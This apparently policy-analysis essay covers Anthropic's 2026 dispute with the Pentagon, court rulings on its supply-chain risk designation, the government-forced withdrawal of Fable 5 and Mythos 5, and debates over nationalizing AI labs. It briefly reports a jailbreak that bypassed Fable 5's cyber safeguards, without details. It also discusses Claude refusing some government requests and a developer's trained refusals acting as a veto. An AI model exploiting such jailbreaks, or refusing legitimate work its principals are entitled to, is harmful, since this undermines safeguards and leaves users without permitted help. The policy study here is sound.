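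OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules under President Biden, and Meta made its announcement the day before the 2024 election, so a wish to please President Trump explains at most part of the companies' move into defense work. In 2025 Anthropic annoyed the Trump administration by refusing to let law enforcement agencies use Claude for some kinds of surveillance. The refusal also frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service, according to a Semafor report that Gizmodo summarized.

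That refusal also counts against the idea that fear of compulsion drove the changes. The government had the power to compel AI developers. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make them report on their most powerful models, though Trump revoked that order in January 2025. None of the companies cited fear of such powers as a reason for its decisions in 2024 or 2025. They might not have admitted it, but a frightened company would probably not have started a dispute over police surveillance. The fear is easier to document in 2026, after the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to allow "any lawful use" of its models.

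Employees had also become less able to stop military work, which helps explain why managers could sign the contracts. Open protest had not clearly fallen, since about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter, roughly the same share as signed the Maven letter across Google in 2018. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who resigned over Maven and says layoffs have weakened workers. She adds that Google learned from the episode and shut down its internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organize.

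### What the government gained

The government gained access to the best commercial models in systems its staff already used. By July 2025, intelligence and defense agencies were running Claude on classified networks through Palantir, and Anthropic had built special versions, called Claude Gov, for national security customers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, was making Claude available to more than 10,000 of its staff. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and that agencies used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

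CDAO was also putting generative AI models into the Maven Smart System, which had grown out of the project Google left. The Pentagon had lost Google as a supplier for a few years, but other companies had kept the program going.

The developers kept the power to decide how the government could use their models. OpenAI's contract required every use to comply with policies that OpenAI wrote and could change. The government wanted wider use, but Anthropic decided which exceptions to allow, and in October 2025 it was planning to add some. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic would let agencies conduct cyber operations with Claude as long as a human was involved, and let Claude recommend responses to foreign intelligence as well as analyze it. Anthropic would also allow agencies to use Claude for war games and military training materials, and give them a separate environment for testing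 future uses.

An AI developer can keep conditions on its product after the sale and train a model to refuse some requests, powers that a private arms maker before 1914 did not have over a gun it had delivered. But on a classified network the company may not be able to see what its customer is doing, so it depends partly on the customer to follow those conditions. In 2023, OpenAI was unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce even its old, clear ban on military use.

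Hiring four developers at once also gave the Pentagon alternatives if one of them refused to allow a use, although moving a new model onto classified networks took time. In January 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that would end the companies' right to refuse any lawful use.

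## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A developer that accepted the clause could no longer forbid legal uses. Anthropic refused to give up two of its limits on use, and within two months Hegseth had declared the company a risk to national security.

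### From the directive to the designation

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of Claude. The Pentagon was planning to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mainly on facts that neither side disputes. Anthropic kept bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and fire without a human decision. Both bans had always applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude.

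Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would give Americans little protection from such surveillance.

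The US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 added to the distrust. Press reports said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this created serious doubt about whether Anthropic would shut its software off, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use, and Michael never identified anything the company had done to stop it.

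Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the Pentagon could not do without it.

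Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and a boycott under which no company that did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

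The Pentagon completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

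### The argument over a supplier's veto

The government argues that officials who answer to the president and the voters should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

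This argument is most persuasive when the supplier is hard to replace, because a commander who has planned an operation around one model cannot easily switch to another halfway through. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, oppose the designation but grant that a supplier that can restrict uses during an operation creates "a single point of failure". Michael also said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to request them in real time. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but it would have involved a company executive in a military decision.

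Anthropic argues that a supplier may set the terms on which it sells. The Pentagon had accepted both limits when it signed the 2025 contract, it could buy from competitors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to one of them. The company said its limits had never affected a mission. In an April brief quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), it added that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems".

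Anthropic's expertise supports one of its limits better than the other. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason not to sell it for a use in which failure would kill people. On surveillance, however, Anthropic's main objection was that the law had fallen behind, although it also worried that Claude might collect more information than its users intended. How much surveillance to allow is a political question that neither Anthropic's engineers nor the Pentagon has special authority to answer, which is why Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI.

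The word "veto" also describes Anthropic's power only loosely. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so it could not cut off service in the middle of a battle, as SpaceX could by disconnecting a Starlink terminal. Its two limits were terms in a contract. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a refusal can stop a task at once. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. The military had a special version, but Anthropic still decided how to train each new version.

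### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, with steel mills and tank factories in mind. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the Act's powers to compel companies vary widely in how far they go and how often presidents have used them.

A **priority order** requires a company to fill the government's order before any other customer's. The government uses these orders routinely, including for software. A priority order would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and wanted different terms.

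The president can also **compel a contract**, requiring a company to accept work it would rather turn down. The **allocation** power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the power since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

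Much depends on whether the company already makes the product the government is demanding. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them order things a company does not ordinarily supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant this. The regulations partly support his view, because they normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

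Suppose the Pentagon had demanded the same Claude without the two contractual limits. The government would argue that only the terms of sale were different. Anthropic would argue that the limits are part of its service and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thinks either side could win, but that the broad wording of the allocation power favors the government.

An order to train the refusals out of Claude would be much harder to defend, because Anthropic would have to build a model that does not yet exist. The government could point out that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court had just struck down Trump's emergency tariffs, refusing to find such a sweeping power in vague wording. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a judge in New York refused, though the FBI was relying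 on a weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment by making Anthropic express values it rejects, but courts have not settled whether a developer's training decisions count as speech.

A government that wanted a model retrained would also need skilled engineers, and it would struggle to tell whether reluctant ones had done the work well. Taking over a cable station was simpler, because a British minister could sign a warrant and the clerks could go on working as before.

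Hegseth never issued an order under the Act. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic would have obeyed one under protest, because refusal is a crime, and would have asked a court within days to suspend it. He also thought the threat alone might work, since a company unsure of its rights may prefer to settle.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a House bill would extend them by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. They had lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025 (Taxpayers for Common Sense). The administration was still funding energy projects under the Act in late October 2026 (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)). This suggests that Congress renewed the Act at least briefly. This evidence is indirect because the power to fund projects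 comes from a different part of the Act than the power to compel contracts.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Before 2026, the only publicly known use of either was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported ties to Russia. Congress had required all challenges under the newer law to be filed in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

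| | Section 3252 (2011) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging a system, maliciously adding functions to it or otherwise subverting it | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding functions, extracting data or otherwise manipulating it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
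| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

The courts' first rulings differed. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott. In April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the court weighed what it called a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

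In her final ruling in August, Lin found that Anthropic was not an adversary. Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The government had largely abandoned its claim that the company could access a deployed model, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI system. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

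Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and his department's rules required. He had to consider milder measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had violated due process by giving it no chance to respond first. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorized the boycott. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his authority, but Lin barred agencies from carrying out his ban.

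The D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law very differently. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade group, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains it to refuse a task. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the company's restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. Anthropic objected that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber" and needs new versions, which Anthropic trains.

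Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that by "manipulate" Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the surrounding words include "sabotage" and "maliciously". In her view, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

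The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains much of the conflict between the rulings. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges also disagreed about why Hegseth acted, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and to Michael's complaints about the company's statements in the press. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

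Both had evidence for their view. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the clause. But if the contract had been the only problem, the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without a boycott or a label that Congress had created with foreign saboteurs in mind.

CCIA fears that the D.C. ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a way to pressure American contractors. The majority's definition is broad, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow review of how each contractor used Claude, so these requirements may be a weak check.

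On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by November 20, and the designation remains in force.

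### What the government obtained

A federal court ruled that the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported in late September, more than six months after the first removal order, that the ruling allows the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude.

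Hegseth had asked in February for Claude without the two limits, but the Pentagon did not get it. The Pentagon also lost the government-wide ban and the boycott. The designation under Section 3252 was narrower than Hegseth's announcement had suggested. Before Lin struck down the designation, government lawyers told her that contractors could use Claude for civilian clients, and even as an ordinary tool for writing military software, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

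Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's technology after Trump announced his ban. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used it in strikes on Iran hours after the announcement. In April Anthropic offered its new Mythos model for cyber defense, and the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency, reportedly began using it. By June the government was so worried about Anthropic's most advanced models that it made the company withdraw them for several weeks.

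The day after Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI, the most prominent replacement for Anthropic, announced a contract to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Musk's xAI had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for classified work. OpenAI said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and contained more safeguards than Anthropic's. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called part of the arrangement "safety theater".

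Endrias and Rozenshtein were also unsure how much OpenAI's safeguards restrict the Pentagon. The published wording ties them to existing laws and Pentagon policies, and the government can change both. If the safeguards would change with them, the Pentagon got the final say over how it uses OpenAI's model, which Anthropic had refused to give it. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as the company claims, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for conditions it accepted from OpenAI the next day.

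Anthropic easily survived the loss of the Pentagon's business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the designation, and it told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but its revenue kept growing and it went public in November. The boycott Hegseth ordered was far more dangerous, because Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, Amazon and Google, are also military contractors. If they had obeyed the order as written, Anthropic could not have kept Claude running.

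## Government control of model releases and the case for nationalization

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned how the military could use Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further by restricting who could use Anthropic's two newest models, and within hours the company withdrew both from all customers. Until then, American developers had held release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom an AI model is made available.

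### The executive order of June 2

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organizations. The model could help a criminal break into a bank's systems as well as help the bank find and fix their weaknesses. The White House spent weeks deciding how to respond. An early draft of an executive order gave the government 90 days to review such models, but President Trump rejected it because he feared it would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

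Trump signed a milder version on June 2. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom they can choose together with the government. The order does not authorize any mandatory license, preclearance or permit (Section 3(c)).

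Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date by which anyone else must have it. Many press reports instead described the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order also does not define a trusted partner. The article predicts that the leading developers will benefit from this vagueness, because they can help write the rules for who gets early access.

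Agencies had 60 days to set up the voluntary system. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic after ten.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations for defensive work. The American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

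Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got past some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

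The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model off the market for Americans too.

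Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a narrow technique that had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, but that every other model Anthropic tested, including a Chinese one, could do the same.

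If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable did not keep this particular ability from anyone. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about a broader jailbreak, which would have given any Fable user the abilities of Mythos.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of attempts, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to assign staff to work with government evaluators, give them earlier access to its most capable models and provide computing power for their research. Bove (2026) notes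 in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to go public and could not easily do so while investors feared another shutdown.

The government took a product off the world market in 90 minutes, whereas the East India Company's directors had waited about ten months for an answer from Bengal. The government had been much slower to find the problem. Its own reviewers had examined Fable before the release, but officials acted on a warning from a company.

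### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before the order against Anthropic. Sam Altman told his staff about plans for a limited release, and discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

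OpenAI complied but said publicly that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The delay was short and OpenAI was under no legal order, but it had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best models.

### Licensing without a statute

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the administration now effectively licenses AI models by setting the standards they must meet, deciding who gets them early and choosing when the public can have them. Congress has not passed a law giving the president this power. Participation is voluntary, but companies know what happened to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's wording supports Conner's reading. He wrote that the government had worked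 with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Only participating companies can see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question directly affects Britain, because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release.

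Conner's main fear is favoritism. A president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. Conner offers no evidence that this has happened, but no public rule would prevent it. Critics on the right also complain about uncertainty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to win approval.

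The legal basis for the June order is also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export license requirement on a single company without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

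The legal argument is strongest for model weights, the numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But Fable's users never received the weights; they sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, expresses doubt that this counts as an export, because the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department might reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

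The administration argues that its system is voluntary and that Trump's order rules out mandatory licensing, but this is hard to accept after June 12. It argues more persuasively that the government cannot wait months for Congress to write a law if a model could help attackers shut down hospitals or payment systems. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass stressed that officials had worked out a partial solution within two weeks while protecting security, according to Fortune (2026). Even Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

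The order may also prove useful later. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable mandatory system would need to be built on a government test for dangerous abilities.

Urgency can justify a temporary order, but it is a poor reason to keep the permanent rules secret. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, as long as a statute sets a fair and transparent process. Much of the dispute is therefore about who decides and on what evidence. Members of Congress have introduced several bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

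### A scale of state control

A government can control a developer in many ways without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a gradual escalation from gathering information, through conditions on release, to building the company into the state's military and intelligence work. In its account, a formal takeover would come only after these steps or in a crisis. The earlier steps amount to soft nationalization, in which the state gains increasing control over a firm's decisions while private investors still own it. The table adapts this sequence and places the United States on it.

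| Level | What the government can do | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Require information about models, tests and incidents | Some state laws; Trump revoked Biden's federal requirement |
| Access | Test and use models before their release | Voluntary, though refusing is risky |
| Release authority | Block or delay a model, or choose its first users | Used against Anthropic by order and with OpenAI by request |
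| Direction | Tell a company what to build and whom to serve first | Threatened against Anthropic in February, not used |
| Ownership | Choose the managers and keep the profits | No stake in a frontier developer |

The United States has not moved up this scale in order. It has already stopped a release, even though it has no general federal reporting law for frontier developers. It has not shown that it can force a company to release a model.

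Reviewing models only at release leaves some risks unaddressed. Helen Toner, who heads a security research center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that a model can be misused inside the company or leak to an adversary before its release. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every three months. The lack of oversight before release matters most when the concern is a decisive strategic advantage, because a developer could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research and pull further ahead. The June order affected work inside Anthropic only by excluding foreign employees.

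According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalization is already under way in the United States, and the leading developers will probably come to resemble defense contractors, privately owned but closely tied to the state. It adds that cloud companies may become informal regulators, as Amazon's role in June suggests. Amazon had no voting stock in Anthropic, but its report helped persuade the government to take action that no shareholder could have taken.

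### The case for nationalization

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to approach superintelligence within a few years and thought that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start a project to build it. His main reasons were military. A startup could not protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and he did not think a chief executive should command a technology that could decide a war. He argued that a government project would have better security and an established chain of command. With a comfortable lead over China, it could also slow down when a model looked dangerous.

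Aschenbrenner thought the companies might join his project more or less voluntarily, through contracts like those between the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin. People often compare the project to the Manhattan Project, but he did not insist that the government own the companies. Part of his forecast has therefore come closer to happening than someone looking only for formal nationalization would conclude, although the companies still run separate, competing projects.

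In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders want the government to take over the two developers only if they fail as businesses. They think the companies could fail because models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones. The government would run research and product development like a national laboratory, and the data centers like public water or power utilities. Congress would oversee the work, and the models would serve the public without advertising.

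Schneier and Sanders's condition does not yet hold, since Anthropic's revenue is growing fast and investors bought its shares in November. Their economic argument also weakens the case for their plan, because if free models really are only a few months behind, a public laboratory would spend billions on abilities that everyone will soon have. They would answer that the public gains from a transparent model even when nobody can profit from it, but a government could build one without taking over OpenAI.

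Others object to private control whether or not the companies make money. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few very rich people should not control it. The safety argument for nationalization is that competing companies have a reason to release models before testing them properly, and each can say that a rival would do so anyway. A single public project would have no domestic rival. Schneier and Sanders add that it could avoid the waste of several companies training similar models.

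### Talent, speed and the steel-seizure case

The most common reply is that the government would ruin what it took over. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes calls for central control as a response to every major new technology. Schneier and Sanders accept that public employees would earn civil-service pay and that some would leave. Their model could avoid part of this problem, because contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories and can pay more than the civil service.

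Secrecy might hurt staffing more than government pay would. Rozenshtein warned that controls on model weights could keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the flaws that worried the government. A classified national project would probably exclude many of them permanently, and some could go to work abroad. The Manhattan Project recruited refugees and British scientists, but it did so in wartime, when they had few better places to work.

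The government would also have to pay for the companies, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the state takes private property. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, which together is about a quarter of annual federal spending. Schneier and Sanders largely avoid this objection by proposing that the government wait for the companies to fail.

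A president could not order a takeover on presidential authority alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. Truman argued that his powers as president and commander in chief were enough. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and the government gave the mills back.

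In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If Congress has done neither, the president acts in a "zone of twilight." Seizing an AI developer without a statute would be very hard to defend under this test. The June 2026 order was easier to defend because the Commerce Department could at least cite an export law, and a court would have had to decide what that law covered.

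Truman's seizure of the steel mills is less reassuring on timing, because the government held them for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, which could be a long time in a fast AI transition. But the seizure changed little inside the mills, where the companies' executives stayed in charge and the workers kept making steel. A government that seized an AI developer to gain its technological lead would need the researchers to keep improving the models, and they could resign.

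### One project or several

Replacing several companies with one government project would also remove a check on the president. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, go to court and keep selling to everyone else, whereas the head of a government laboratory who refused an order could be dismissed the same day. Democratic control would depend on Congress and the courts restraining the executive, and neither took part in the decision to withdraw Fable in June.

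Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined this trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which considers three effects of merging the Western projects into one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

A merger would reduce racing between American companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips and researchers might lengthen the American lead, while bureaucracy and the lack of competition might shorten it, and China might respond by speeding up.

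The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer places to protect and could get more government help, but it would be a more attractive target. The government could also help several private projects protect themselves.

Forethought was most confident about concentration of power. If several projects have similar abilities, each can notice and resist another's attempt to seize control, and customers can choose between suppliers. If there is only one project, whoever controls it has no equal. Mainly for this reason, Forethought tentatively concluded that a single project would be worse. Aschenbrenner would reply that private projects do not stay equal for long, and that he would rather see the winner under a constitution than under a chief executive. The choice depends partly on how large a lead one expects the leading project to have. Forethought's argument fits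 the present better, because several developers are close together at the end of 2026.

A national project would also affect other countries' decisions. The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington treats its developers as military assets, the more reason Beijing has to see every safety standard as a way to contain China. Both governments might then tie their developers more closely to the state and trust each other less. Foreign customers might turn to open models, especially Chinese ones, that Washington cannot switch off. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested an international body like the nuclear inspectorate, possibly with China as a member. Such a body might work with private or public developers, but it would be harder to set up once each side had a secret national project.

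### Four triggers for harder control

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push the United States toward running AI developers' operations or taking over the companies. The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking, biology or doing AI research by itself. The second is officials learning too late about a major training run or a jump in ability. The third is military dependence, because armed forces that rely on a model will demand guaranteed access and the power to overrule its maker. The fourth is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough that appears to threaten the American lead.

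Mythos was an early example of the first trigger, and the government responded by controlling its release rather than taking ownership. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the military depended on the company to some extent, but the government had other suppliers and turned to them. It would lose that option if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest. Loss of visibility would then be the most dangerous trigger, since officials might discover the lead only after the company had begun to use it.

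## State and firm in China's AI sector compared with the United States

The Chinese government has more ways than the American government to monitor an AI developer, and it can use them to change the company's decisions without owning it. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many tools rarely needs to seize a firm. Officials first used most of these tools on news apps, online shopping and finance, before today's AI models existed.

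### Party committees, golden shares and state funds

Chinese law requires companies to let Communist Party members form an organization at work, and party rules call for one wherever there are at least three members. In most private firms, the party organization has no formal vote on business decisions, but a company in trouble has reason to listen to it. In April 2018, regulators closed ByteDance's joke-sharing app, calling its content vulgar. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized within a day and promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. Outsiders know little about what party organizations do at AI developers in ordinary times.

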